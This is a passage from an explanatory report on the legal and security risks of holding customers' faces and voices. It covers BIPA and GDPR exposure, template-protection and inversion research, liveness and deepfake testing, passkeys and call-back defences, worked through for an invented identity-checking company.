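The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader because it protects all personal data. A named selfie or voice recording falls under it even if no software computes a template. A company needs a lawful basis to hold the file, may keep it only as long as necessary, and must delete it on request in many circumstances. These duties apply to the samples that BIPA mostly does not cover, and they also bind companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

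The GDPR forbids companies from processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Under the regulation's introductory text, a photograph falls into this category only when technical processing allows someone to be uniquely identified. The European test depends on the purpose of the processing, whereas American courts applying BIPA have asked whether the data could be used to identify someone. A face mesh used only to try on glasses would probably fall outside the European prohibition, but BIPA might still apply if the mesh could identify the customer.

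Consent has to be a real choice, so a regulator may regard it as invalid if a service offers customers no other way to prove who they are, however clear the wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including to its treatment of biometric checks that users control, so an assessor needs to confirm which version is in force.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €30 million could therefore be fined up to €20 million, even though 4% of its turnover is only €1.2 million. Fines are usually much lower than the maximum, but the Dutch regulator fined the face-search company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building its database from online photos.

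People can also claim compensation in court, though without BIPA's fixed sums. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must show that a violation of the regulation caused them damage, which BIPA does not require. The court later accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse after a leak can be damage.

### What companies have paid

Meta paid the largest sums. It settled BIPA claims over Tag Suggestions for $650 million, with final approval in February 2021. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), the training suit described earlier, also lists $68.5 million over Instagram in 2023 and $1.4 billion paid to Texas in 2024.

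Those totals look less dramatic per person affected. The $650 million settlement covered about 6.9 million people in Illinois, or $94 each, roughly 9% of the minimum damages under the Act. Only about 1.6 million people claimed, so each received several times that amount. The Texas payment equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, in a state of about 30 million people. That money went to the state, not to the users.

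Other settlements have been much smaller:

- Onfido, the identity-checking firm in the 2022 ruling, agreed in 2023 to pay $28.5 million.
- White Castle, a hamburger chain that scanned its workers' fingerprints, agreed in 2024 to pay $9.4 million.
- Google agreed in 2025 to pay $8.75 million over face and voice models made for Illinois pupils who used its education software.
- Clearview AI couldn't afford a large cash payment, so its 2025 settlement gave class members a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on an earlier valuation.

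The invented company is most like Onfido in its business and White Castle in its numbers. White Castle had estimated that up to 9,500 workers might be able to claim, so its settlement comes to a little under $1,000 per person before lawyers' fees.

### Why *Clay v. Union Pacific* matters

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates BIPA every time it scans somebody without consent, not only the first time. White Castle estimated that its damages might exceed $17 billion, far more than it paid to settle. That risk probably made the settlement larger.

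Illinois changed the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of section 15(b), and that person can recover at most once. A similar rule applies under section 15(d) to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending lawsuits.

In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, decided on 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois held that the limit applies to those cases too. The court combined three appeals to settle the question, according to McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026). The amendment changed the Act's section on damages but not the duties in section 15, so applying it to old cases doesn't alter what companies had to do at the time.

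Suppose the invented company had scanned 10,000 Illinois customers without proper consent once a month for five years. At $1,000 per scan, damages would be 60 × 10,000 × $1,000, or $600 million. At $1,000 per person, they would be $10 million. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, but the Illinois Supreme Court could still read the amendment differently.

Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) adds that *Clay* strengthens the argument that fixed damages are discretionary. Under the Act, a winning plaintiff "may" recover them. On this view, a judge who finds a violation could award less than $1,000 per person or nothing, though a company would be unwise to rely on that when budgeting.

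### The invented company's exposure

The fixed damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. The figures below are the damages if all 10,000 of the company's Illinois customers have valid claims. They exclude lawyers' fees, which a court can add.

| How a court counts | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
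|---|---|---|
| One recovery per customer | $10 million | $50 million |
| Two subsections counted separately | $20 million | $100 million |

The second row reflects some plaintiffs' argument that a company breaks both section 15(b) and section 15(d) if it collects face templates without a release and passes them to a supplier without consent. The 2024 amendment allows one recovery for each section but leaves unclear whether a customer can collect both.

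Even the second row is not a strict ceiling. The amendment limits repeated claims only for the same identifier and the same method, so a face template and a voiceprint could count separately. The limit on disclosure claims applies per recipient, so sharing data with two suppliers might count twice. The amendment sets no limit on claims under the duties on retention, profit and security. Courts would probably resist adding all of these together for one sign-up check, but the total for negligence could still exceed $20 million.

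Settlements give a more realistic figure. The company would pay about $900,000 at Facebook's rate, which was 9% of minimum damages, and nearly $10 million at White Castle's. For a small business, legal fees might be a serious cost well before any settlement. The company can also check how many of the 10,000 people signed a valid release. Most of them may have, which would reduce the number of claims.

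### Consent through terms of use

Meta won a different voiceprint case. California resident Nicholas Robinson alleged that Meta had violated an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint during a Messenger call. According to Davis, in *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 15 September 2026 that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service.

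This helps companies less in Illinois. BIPA requires a written notice that states the specific purpose and period of collection, followed by a signed release. Terms of service could in principle meet these requirements, since electronic signatures are valid, but a general sentence about using customers' content to improve a service would not. A separate BIPA case against Meta continues (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

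A company can't easily use its terms to avoid Illinois law either. In *Hartman v. Meta*, a suit over Messenger and Messenger Kids, Meta argued that its terms made California law apply. DLA Piper's *Illinois law trumps Meta's California choice of law provision* (2026) reports that a federal court in Illinois refused to apply it, because courts there won't enforce such clauses when they would undermine the state's basic biometric protections. The invented company should therefore assume that BIPA protects its Illinois customers even if its terms choose another state's law.

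### Liability when nobody is impersonated

BIPA lets any "person aggrieved" by a violation sue. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that the person needn't have suffered any further harm, such as a data leak, an AI fake or a financial loss. Federal courts, unlike state courts, also require a concrete injury. They have found that making someone's face template without consent is enough. But courts have treated the retention policy duty as owed to the public in general, which is partly why Zellmer lost his claim about Facebook's policy.

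Illinois customers make up 5% of the invented company's total, so the placeholder estimate of 15 extra victims over five years implies an average of 0.75 victims there. Possible BIPA damages are $10 million or more. If the company combined the harm to victims and the damages into one total, BIPA would account for almost all of it, and the company might conclude that better consent forms were the best safeguard it could buy.

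Consent forms are worth fixing quickly because the changes cost little. Each release should name the data, its purpose, how long the company will keep it and which suppliers will receive it. But a signed release does not make it harder for a fraudster to clone a voice from a recording. Deleting samples that are no longer needed reduces both legal exposure and the risk of impersonation. Neither step cancels claims over data the company has already collected, and Illinois gives people five years to bring them.

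## Protecting the data that is kept

A company can reduce what a thief would get by not collecting the data, deleting it after the check, keeping a template instead of the sample, or protecting the template. The earlier options are safer because a company can't leak data it doesn't have. The table shows how each option affects the three routes from a data store to a fake.

| Choice | Cloning from samples | Template inversion | Training a model on the data | Cost to the service |
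|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't collect | Closed | Closed | Closed | Gives up the check, or runs it on the customer's device |
| Delete after the check | Closed once every copy is gone | Closed if the template goes too | Closed for future models | Has no picture for settling disputes |
| Keep only a template | Closed | Open | Mostly closed | Can't recompute templates for a new recognition model |
| Protect the template | Open if samples remain | Harder | Open if samples remain | Loses some accuracy or speed, and has to guard a key |

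### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks in which outside firms receive and store as little data as possible. Some data can be given up without loss, such as the invented company's unused depth scans. Before recording more speech, the company should be able to explain what checking the spoken words achieves that a typed code would not.

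The company needs a selfie to compare each customer with the photo on their identity document. The customer's phone could make the comparison, as it does for face unlock, but the company would then have to trust a result from a device that a fraudster might control.

Deleting selfie videos reduces how many a company holds without changing the check. If the 200,000 customers joined evenly over five years, about 110 joined each day. A company that deletes every video after a day holds about 110 at any time. But if its backups keep each file for 90 days, it still holds about 10,000.

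The main drawback of deleting the picture is that nobody can look at it again if a customer later says that somebody else opened the account. Money-laundering rules may also require the company's clients to keep some record of the check. Keeping samples for a fixed period, such as 30 days, would cover most quick disputes.

Deleting the pictures also makes it harder to switch recognition models, but the company could make the switch as customers log in. Once the old model has accepted a customer's new selfie, the new model can compute a template from it, and the company can then delete the picture. Customers who never log in would have to enrol again.

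### What template protection should achieve

Templates that outsiders can invert are a poor substitute for deletion, so the company has to protect any it keeps. Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, give the properties that the field expects, based on an international standard:

- Irreversibility means that nobody can feasibly compute the original biometric data from the protected template.
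- Unlinkability means that nobody can tell that two protected templates, perhaps in different companies' databases, came from the same person.
- Renewability means that a company can cancel a leaked template and make a new one from the same face, much as it would reset a password.

The system should also recognise people about as well as it did before.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes replacing a stolen template by enrolling the person again with a different, equally accurate recognition model. The old template then stops working at login, but anyone who can run the old model may still be able to rebuild the face from it. The paper argues that neural networks are difficult to reverse, but the inversion studies contradict this. It also argues that templates are hard to link without detailed knowledge of how the models were trained,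 but Han and colleagues' translation step needed only black-box access.

### Three kinds of protection and their keys

Most protection depends on a secret key, so an assessor has to ask what happens if a thief gets the key too. Stragapede and colleagues designed for this case because they work on humanitarian aid. When the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, they obtained biometric devices that the US Army had left behind, which held data about Afghan civilians. Anyone who seizes such a device may have the templates, the software and the keys together.

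**Transformation with a secret key** changes the template's numbers in a way that depends on the key. The system applies the same change to each new capture and compares the results directly. This is fast, but if someone steals the key, the template's safety depends on how hard the transformation is to undo.

**Binding a template to a cryptographic key** avoids storing the template. In a simplified example, the key is a single 1, written three times as 111 so that the system can correct small errors. The customer's face gives the bits 101, which differ from 111 only in the middle bit. The system stores that difference as 010, along with a hash of the key, a scrambled value that it can check but not unscramble. A new selfie gives 100. Flipping the middle bit makes 110, which is mostly 1s, so the system recovers the key and the hash matches. A stranger's face gives 010, which becomes 000, so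 the system recovers 0 and the hash does not match. Real schemes use much longer keys. Stragapede and colleagues judged that these methods tend to lose accuracy, and that their irreversibility and unlinkability had proved fragile in some cases.

**Comparison under encryption** mostly uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. A server can compare two templates without seeing either, and accuracy barely changes. The comparison takes more computing, and the protection lasts only while the decryption key stays secret. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) point out in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* that a thief who breaks into a server holding both the templates and the key can decrypt everything, so they assume that the sensor capturing the new sample holds the key.

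### PolyProtect

PolyProtect is a transformation method for face templates, published in 2022 by Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel of Idiap, the institute behind many of the inversion studies. Each person has their own key of ten whole numbers: five coefficients between −50 and 50, and the exponents 1 to 5 in some order. The method turns each group of five template numbers into one:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

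Here v₁ to v₅ are the template numbers, the c's are the coefficients and the e's are the exponents.

In a simplified example with groups of two, a person's key gives p = 3v₁² − 2v₂. If the template numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, then p = 1.08 − 1.6 = −0.52. A thief who knows both the key and the result still can't tell which numbers produced it, because infinitely many other pairs, such as 0.2 and 0.32, also give −0.52.

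Neighbouring groups can share numbers. With groups of five, a template of 512 numbers becomes 103 numbers if the groups don't overlap, and 508 if each group shares four numbers with the next. Greater overlap preserves more information, so the system recognises people more accurately. It also gives a thief more equations for the same 512 unknowns, so fewer templates fit the stolen result.

#### The May 2026 study

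*A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) reports an attack on PolyProtect by its own designers. They assumed that the attacker had the protected template, the algorithm and the person's key. A program searched for a template that would produce nearly the same protected version, and the attack succeeded if that template matched the original, unprotected one. The 2022 tests had tried to recover the template's length as well as its direction. The new attack looked only for the direction, which is all that cosine similarity uses, and worked much better.

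To fix this, the designers had the software test keys before enrolling somebody. It draws a random key, attacks the result, and tries another key if the attack succeeds. The table shows the results for one recognition model on 337 people photographed in controlled conditions, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Numbers shared between groups | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Genuine pairs rejected, random keys | Genuine pairs rejected, selected keys |
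|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

With random keys, the company must choose between accuracy and safety. With selected keys, inversion almost always fails whatever the overlap, so the designers recommend an overlap of three numbers, which reduces accuracy the least. They advise against four because the software couldn't find a safe key for everyone. On infrared pictures of people in cars, the recommended setting still rejected 10% to 14% of genuine pairs.

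Selecting a key took 12 to 30 minutes per person at that setting, depending on how strictly the software judged the keys. At 12 minutes each, selecting keys for 200,000 customers one at a time would take one machine 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years.

The templates also need scaling to a common length first. Without this step, PolyProtect rejected 8% to 53% of genuine pairs from one model at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

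#### The October 2026 study

Personal keys create a problem for services that need to catch people who enrol twice. An aid agency may want to stop someone from claiming two rations, or a bank to spot one face behind several accounts. Because PolyProtect makes templates with different keys unlinkable, the same face enrolled twice with different keys would look like two people. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) reports that about 90% of same-person comparisons failed when each capture had its own key.

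The researchers therefore tested one key for everybody. When the shared key was drawn at random, the attack inverted 91% to 100% of templates at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. When the software selected the shared key in advance, by testing candidates on random numbers instead of faces, the attack inverted only 0.1% to 1.1%. Selecting a shared key in advance also removes the wait at enrolment, because the company can do it before it has any customers. Accuracy was slightly worse than with selected personal keys.

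These results look good for selected keys, but the designers ran the tests themselves and used only one kind of attack. They describe it as the most powerful found so far, though a better attack had already replaced the one from 2022. Stragapede and colleagues had used the older attack on the faces of 942 people from an aid project in Ethiopia. They found almost no successful inversions except at the two highest overlaps, but that result is now weak evidence about PolyProtect with random keys.

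In another test of PolyProtect, impostors applied a customer's stolen key to their own faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and an overlap of three, the system then recognised 90.3% of genuine users, compared with 95.0% when keys were secret and 94.3% with no protection. Some of PolyProtect's accuracy evidently comes from the key working like a password. In a further test, the attacker had several protected templates made from one original with different keys, and each additional template made recovering the original more likely. Repeatedly renewing a leaked template could therefore weaken the protection, though making each new one from a fresh selfie would probably help.

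### Attacks that learn to undo protection

Han and colleagues also tried rebuilding faces from partial and protected templates. When they used less than 30% of the numbers in an ordinary template, 32.5% of the rebuilt faces still passed one checking model, at a false match rate of 1 in 100. This supports the earlier finding that splitting a template between servers gives little protection.

The attack on protected templates used a network trained on the protected versions and passed the network's output to a face generator. The network did not take the person's key as an input. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces accepted at the same threshold, averaged over four models that checked them.

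| Protection | How the researchers set it up | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83% |
| MLP-Hash | The same random setting for everybody | 66% |
| SlerpFace | The designers' default settings | 28% |
| PolyProtect | Personal keys, 508 numbers per template | 20% |

These numbers are alarming for templates that are supposed to be irreversible, but two of the setups were weaker than they needed to be. MLP-Hash is meant to use a different random setting for each person, and using the same one for everyone let the network learn a single transformation. The PolyProtect templates had 508 numbers, the length produced by an overlap that its designers advise against. Results also varied widely around the 20% average; one lenient model accepted half of the PolyProtect faces, and the others accepted 6% to 15%.

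The study therefore doesn't show that PolyProtect fails with selected keys and less overlap. PolyProtect's designers haven't shown that those keys resist a trained network either, because they tested only programs that search for a solution. An assessor should ask for a test against a trained network before relying on PolyProtect, especially with a shared key.

#### FaceLinkGen and disguised pictures

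Privacy-preserving recognition systems disguise the picture on the customer's phone so that the service never sees the face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, tested MinusFace, PartialFace and DecoyFace, three such systems that use no secret key. The attacker in their tests is the service provider itself, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. It can run the disguising software on public photographs but can't see how the software works inside.

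The researchers trained a recognition model to compute an ordinary face template from the disguised picture, then gave the template to a generator to rebuild the face. Two commercial face-comparison services, Face++ and Amazon's, compared the rebuilt faces with the original photos. Face++ accepted 81% to 99% of them and Amazon 75% to 99.6%. DecoyFace was the most resistant on both services.

Amazon's service compared each rebuilt face with a different photo of the same person. It accepted 93% of faces rebuilt from undisguised pictures, compared with 89% for PartialFace, 78% for MinusFace and 42% for DecoyFace. By this measure, PartialFace provided almost no protection, while DecoyFace more than halved the acceptance rate.

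The MinusFace and PartialFace papers reported that their systems withstood attempts to reconstruct the original picture. Guo and colleagues repeated that kind of attack and found that the network used in the original tests had been badly trained. With better training, its success rate against MinusFace on Face++ rose from 0% to 99.8%. The DecoyFace paper had a stronger claim, because the system mixes in another person's face and direct reconstruction does produce that decoy, as reported. The template method still recovered the real person, because the system has to preserve identity to recognise anybody. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild DecoyFace from its published description, though their version's main results came close to the originals.

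The study suggests adding a secret key to the conversion or using encryption. The key would have to be kept from the provider, since the provider is the attacker. The invented company is in a similar position because it relies on suppliers. If a supplier says it can't see customers' faces, the company should ask whether the supplier can also run the software that disguises them.

### Attacks that use only the system's answers

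A system that compares encrypted templates must still accept or reject each login. Rahimi and colleagues showed that these decisions can be enough to recover a template without decrypting anything. Each decision shows whether a submitted template is close enough to the customer's, and an attacker can combine many of them to work out the customer's template. The attacker must be able to submit arbitrary lists of numbers under the customer's name, for example by controlling the sensor, and to make thousands of attempts.

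The attack in the January 2026 paper took about 10,400 to 11,300 attempts per person. The researchers then rebuilt faces from the recovered templates of 300 people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the model that produced the templates matched at least 99% of the rebuilt faces to the original photo, and 77% or 95% to another photo of the same person, depending on which model it was. When a different model compared the rebuilt faces with a different photo, it accepted 55% or 34%. The researchers did not test the accept-or-reject attack on a working encrypted system, but it should also work there because encryption is not meant to change the system's answers.

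In the follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) used a face generator to rule out templates that no real face would produce, which cut the number of attempts to about 2,000. If the system returned similarity scores, about 50 attempts were enough. They say the result applies to any protection that preserves accuracy.

The defences against this attack lie outside the encryption. With a limit of five attempts a day, 2,000 attempts against one customer would take more than a year. The server can also remove one of the attack's main assumptions by computing templates itself from a camera image, so that an attacker cannot submit a ready-made list of numbers.

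### Protecting voiceprints

Researchers seem to have tested protected voiceprints much less than protected face templates. *ChaRVoC* (Vo-Hoang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a login that combines the user's voice, a memorised secret and a challenge that changes each time. Changing the secret replaces the template, and the challenge is meant to stop a thief from replaying an old recording. The paper compares the method's recognition performance with that of three older methods on three collections of speech. The drawback is that customers must remember a secret, which voice login was supposed to spare them.

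ChaRVoC includes a mathematical proof that nobody can invert the stored template. PolyProtect is a reason for caution, because its designers had a sound proof that no unique inverse exists, but their program still found templates close enough to pass. An assessor should ask whether ChaRVoC's proof rules out near matches as well as exact recovery.

Encryption should work for voiceprints much as it does for face templates, because systems compare both the same way. The attack on accept-or-reject answers would probably apply to voiceprints too. Stragapede and colleagues tested PolyProtect on faces and fingerprints, but not on voices.

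### The invented company's choice

The company should delete the depth scans now and stop recording speech unless it can justify the recordings. After 30 days, it should delete each selfie video and any speech it still records. It should also keep them out of long-term backups and make its suppliers do the same. It should do all this before working on templates, since protecting templates helps little while the selfies remain.

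It should compare the templates under encryption, using a server that returns only "accept" or "reject". Encryption reduces accuracy only slightly, and the computing is manageable for a login, which needs only one comparison. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 system that took 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces. At that speed, checking a new customer against all 200,000 templates for duplicates would take about nine and a half minutes, which is acceptable if the check runs overnight.

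PolyProtect with selected keys is the better choice for an aid agency whose devices might fall into hostile hands, because it is designed to protect the stored data even if the key is stolen. For this company, it would mean more failed logins. In the May study's phone videos of 70 people, selected keys raised the rejection rate for genuine pairs from 0.3% to 1.5% for one model at the recommended overlap. If every customer logged in once, an increase of that size would mean 2,400 more rejections.

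Encryption is the right choice only if the key is stored separately from the templates. A separate organisation or a dedicated security device should hold the key, which must never be included in the backups, since these currently contain nearly everything else. The company should also limit login attempts per customer and compute every template on its own server.

With these changes, a thief would find about 3,300 customers' selfies on an average day instead of 200,000. If the key stayed safe, the placeholder estimate of extra victims would fall from 15 to about 0.25. The review contractor's policy is to keep stills from failed checks for 180 days, which would undo part of that gain. The company should therefore renegotiate that contract first.

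## Limiting what a copied face or voice can open

A customer can replace a leaked password but not their face or voice. Deleting or encrypting data at one company also does nothing about copies already stolen or videos that customers post themselves. Some of the protection therefore has to be where a fraudster would use a copy, such as a bank's login page or call centre, or the office that approves payments.

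### Liveness detection

In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows a camera a printed photo, a picture on a screen or a mask. Passive liveness detection analyses an ordinary selfie for signs of a fake, such as the texture of paper. Active detection asks the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Both kinds can accept a fake or reject a live person, and test reports abbreviate the rates of these errors as APCER and BPCER, respectively. A buyer can learn little from a vendor who quotes only one rate, because a check that rejected everybody would stop every attack.

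The most useful independent tests come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which recruits volunteers and tests commercial products on ordinary phones. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* covers the 2024 round, which tested 21 liveness products with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. The median product made errors on 2% of the printed photos and screens, and the worst on 88%. Wrongful rejections of live people came mostly from the active products, which rejected 9% of adults up to 45 and 20% of older people.

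DHS followed this with a 2025 contest, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and published the liveness results in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive products met the minimum standard for accepting live people, but only one met the minimum for stopping fakes. Of the six active products, two met the standard for accepting live people and three met the standard for stopping fakes. A company that tested a typical passive product on its own staff would probably find that it worked smoothly, but would not learn how well it stopped fakes.

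The table shows three of the better products.

| Product | Fakes accepted | Live people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| An unnamed active product | 0% | About 6% |

Paravision (2026) announced that it had beaten the best active product on both security and user experience. It did beat Idemia's active product on both, but the unnamed product in the last row stopped every attack and missed the DHS standard for accepting live people by only one percentage point.

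The invented company signs up about 40,000 customers a year. A product like Paravision's would wrongly reject fewer than 200 of them, and one like Idemia's about 1,900. If another 400 applicants a year were fraudsters showing a fake to the camera, a product like Paravision's would let about 7 of them past the liveness check, one like Idemia's about 13, and the worst product of 2024 about 350. These numbers are rough, because real fraudsters may use better or worse fakes than the testers did.

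#### Poor light and look-alikes

Some products reject more live people when conditions are less controlled. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive products on selfies of 634 volunteers, taken on three phones. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of live people. In office lighting with staff helping, seven of the nine kept rejections under 3% on every phone. Four did when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in dim light. One product rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung phone. The study didn't include any attacks, so it can't show whether the products that held up across conditions are also good at stopping attacks.

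A perfect liveness check would still accept a live person who isn't the customer. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports on another part of the rally, in which 16 products compared selfies with identity documents. For the median product, the false match rate was about 11 times higher for impostors demographically similar to the document's owner than for impostors chosen at random. Only Paravision's product kept the rate below 1 in 10,000 for similar impostors. A thief with 200,000 stolen selfies could look for customers who resemble an accomplice and would then not need a generated fake.

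At sign-up, checking the identity document matters as much as checking the selfie. DHS tested seven document-checking products in the rally. One met the target for rejecting forgeries and a different one met the target for accepting real documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. If the software accepts a forged licence with the fraudster's own photo on it, the fraudster can pass both the liveness check and the face match using their own face.

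### Video that never passes a camera

In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds a video file into the software in place of the camera's output. Liveness detection that looks for paper, screens and masks may find nothing wrong, because the video contains none of these. A good deepfake shows a moving face, which may turn on request.

DHS treats digital injection attacks as a separate problem. In December 2024 it asked developers for ways to secure live video other than existing liveness products, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. The basic defence is to establish where the video came from, as Apple's phones do by signing each Face ID capture. A company that checks customers through a web page on a laptop has much less evidence of the video's source.

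A second defence, useful but not dependable, is to examine the video for signs that software generated it. According to NIST's *GenAI*, a programme for testing deepfake detectors, current detectors lose 45% to 50% of their performance when they move from one setting to another. An assessor should therefore discount a vendor's results on its own collection of fakes and ask how the detector performed on generators it was not trained on.

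The 2025 DHS results provide little evidence about injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* lists photographs, displays, face masks and unspecified other techniques, and the named ones all need a camera. The next round, RIVR-2, extends the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Biometric Update, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, 2026). Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that RIVR-2 will also use harder test data, and that DHS plans to name the products in the round after that. DHS was still inviting entries in September 2026, and no results seem to be out. None of these rounds covers voices.

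Europe is making such tests compulsory for qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures among other things. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that, under rules from the standards body ETSI, these providers have until the end of 2026 to be tested against presentation and injection attacks and for face-matching accuracy. The invented company may not be one of these providers, but it can ask its liveness supplier for the same tests, with both error rates reported for each phone model its customers use.

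### Asking for a key instead of a likeness

Better detection makes a copied face harder to use, and a company can make the copy nearly useless by requiring something it doesn't include. The strongest common option is a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that the customer's device creates for one website or app. The device keeps the private key and gives the company the public key. At login, the company sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the company checks the signature with the public key.

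In a toy version of one signature method, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. The company sends 4. The device raises 4 to the power 7, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The company raises 16 to the power 3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the number it sent. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with the sizes real systems use.

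The customer may still use their face to unlock the phone before it signs, but the face comparison stays on the phone. A thief with the customer's selfie would need the phone as well. If the company's database leaks, the thief gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. A fake website can't collect a usable signature either, because the phone ties each passkey to the genuine address.

Similarly, NIST's 2025 guidelines, which apply to US federal agencies and influence many companies, allow a biometric at login only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key the customer has registered. They classify codes sent by text message as a restricted method, so agencies that use them must also offer something stronger, and they don't allow codes sent by email. For remote identity checks, they require protection against injected video and forged media. Biometric Update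 reports that they also include DHS's advice to choose document checks with error rates below 10%.

Requiring a text code as well as a face check is still much safer than a face check alone. If a fake passes the face check 90% of the time and the fraudster has a 5% chance of getting the code, the fraud succeeds 4.5% of the time. That calculation assumes that passing the face check and getting the code are independent. The GoldPickaxe phone malware took both face recordings and text messages from victims, and against that kind of attack a second factor on the same phone adds little.

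Account recovery is often the weakest point of these systems. Customers lose phones, and many companies then let them back in after a selfie or a call. A fraudster with a copy of the customer's face only needs to say that the phone is gone. Recovery should instead require a second registered device, a printed code or a fresh check of the identity document. The company should also delay recovery by a day or two and warn the customer through their other contact details. Passkeys synchronised through a cloud account are easier to recover, but whoever takes over that account may get them.

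At the invented company, a new customer could register a passkey right after the sign-up check and use it from then on. The customer would have to prove their identity by face only once, when the company also has a document to compare the face with. The company could then delete the customer's template, unless it needs the template to look for duplicate accounts. It would need the encrypted comparison it was planning only for people who can't or won't use a passkey.

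### Voices on the telephone

A call centre has fewer options, since a phone line carries no picture and many callers want help because they can't log in. Banks adopted voice recognition to spare these callers a string of security questions. Suppose a system accepts 95% of genuine customers, 1% of strangers and 60% of good voice clones. A match is then 95 times as likely from the customer as from a stranger, but only about 1.6 times as likely from the customer as from a clone. It is therefore very good evidence that the caller is not a fraudster using their own voice, but it does almost nothing to rule out one who has cloned the customer's voice from a recording.

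A failed match is more informative than a successful one. With the same numbers, a clone fails 40% of the time and the customer 5%, so the clone is eight times as likely to fail. A bank could therefore keep voice comparison, but only as a reason to ask more questions. It would still need to hold voiceprints and bear the legal and security costs of doing so, and many banks may reasonably decide that a warning signal isn't worth those costs.

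OpenAI recommended phasing out voice login for bank accounts when it previewed a voice-cloning model in 2024. It had an interest in banks adapting before it released the product, but the experiments on cloned speech support the advice. A bank that drops voice login needs an alternative for customers without smartphones and for blind customers who find voice convenient. A small device that generates codes or a PIN typed on the phone's keypad would work for many of them.

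When the fake is aimed at a person, the best defence is a call-back. The employee or relative hangs up and rings the person the caller claimed to be, using a number they already had. The US Federal Trade Commission gives families the same advice. In the Arup case, one call to a real executive's usual number would probably have ended the fraud. Unlike training staff to listen for odd pauses, a call-back works however good the clone is. It fails if the fraudster has taken over the number, so a bank should be wary of a number that changed recently.

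Companies tend to give up on call-backs because they are slow and can feel insulting to a senior person. Call-backs work better as a fixed rule for every payment above a certain amount, so that no junior employee has to decide whether to doubt the boss's voice.

### Consent checks and protective noise

Voice-cloning services could refuse to copy people who haven't agreed. The weakest check is a box for the user to tick. In a stronger one, the speaker reads a sentence that the service has just chosen, and the service compares that voice with the uploaded recording. Google's avatar enrolment similarly has users read out numbers. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. Some may have added one since.

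Even if all six had strong consent checks, determined fraudsters could run a downloadable model such as Qwen's themselves. The checks probably matter most against impulsive users, such as an angry former partner or a pupil cloning a teacher, because they are likely to use the first service they find. The checks also give investigators an account and a payment record to look for.

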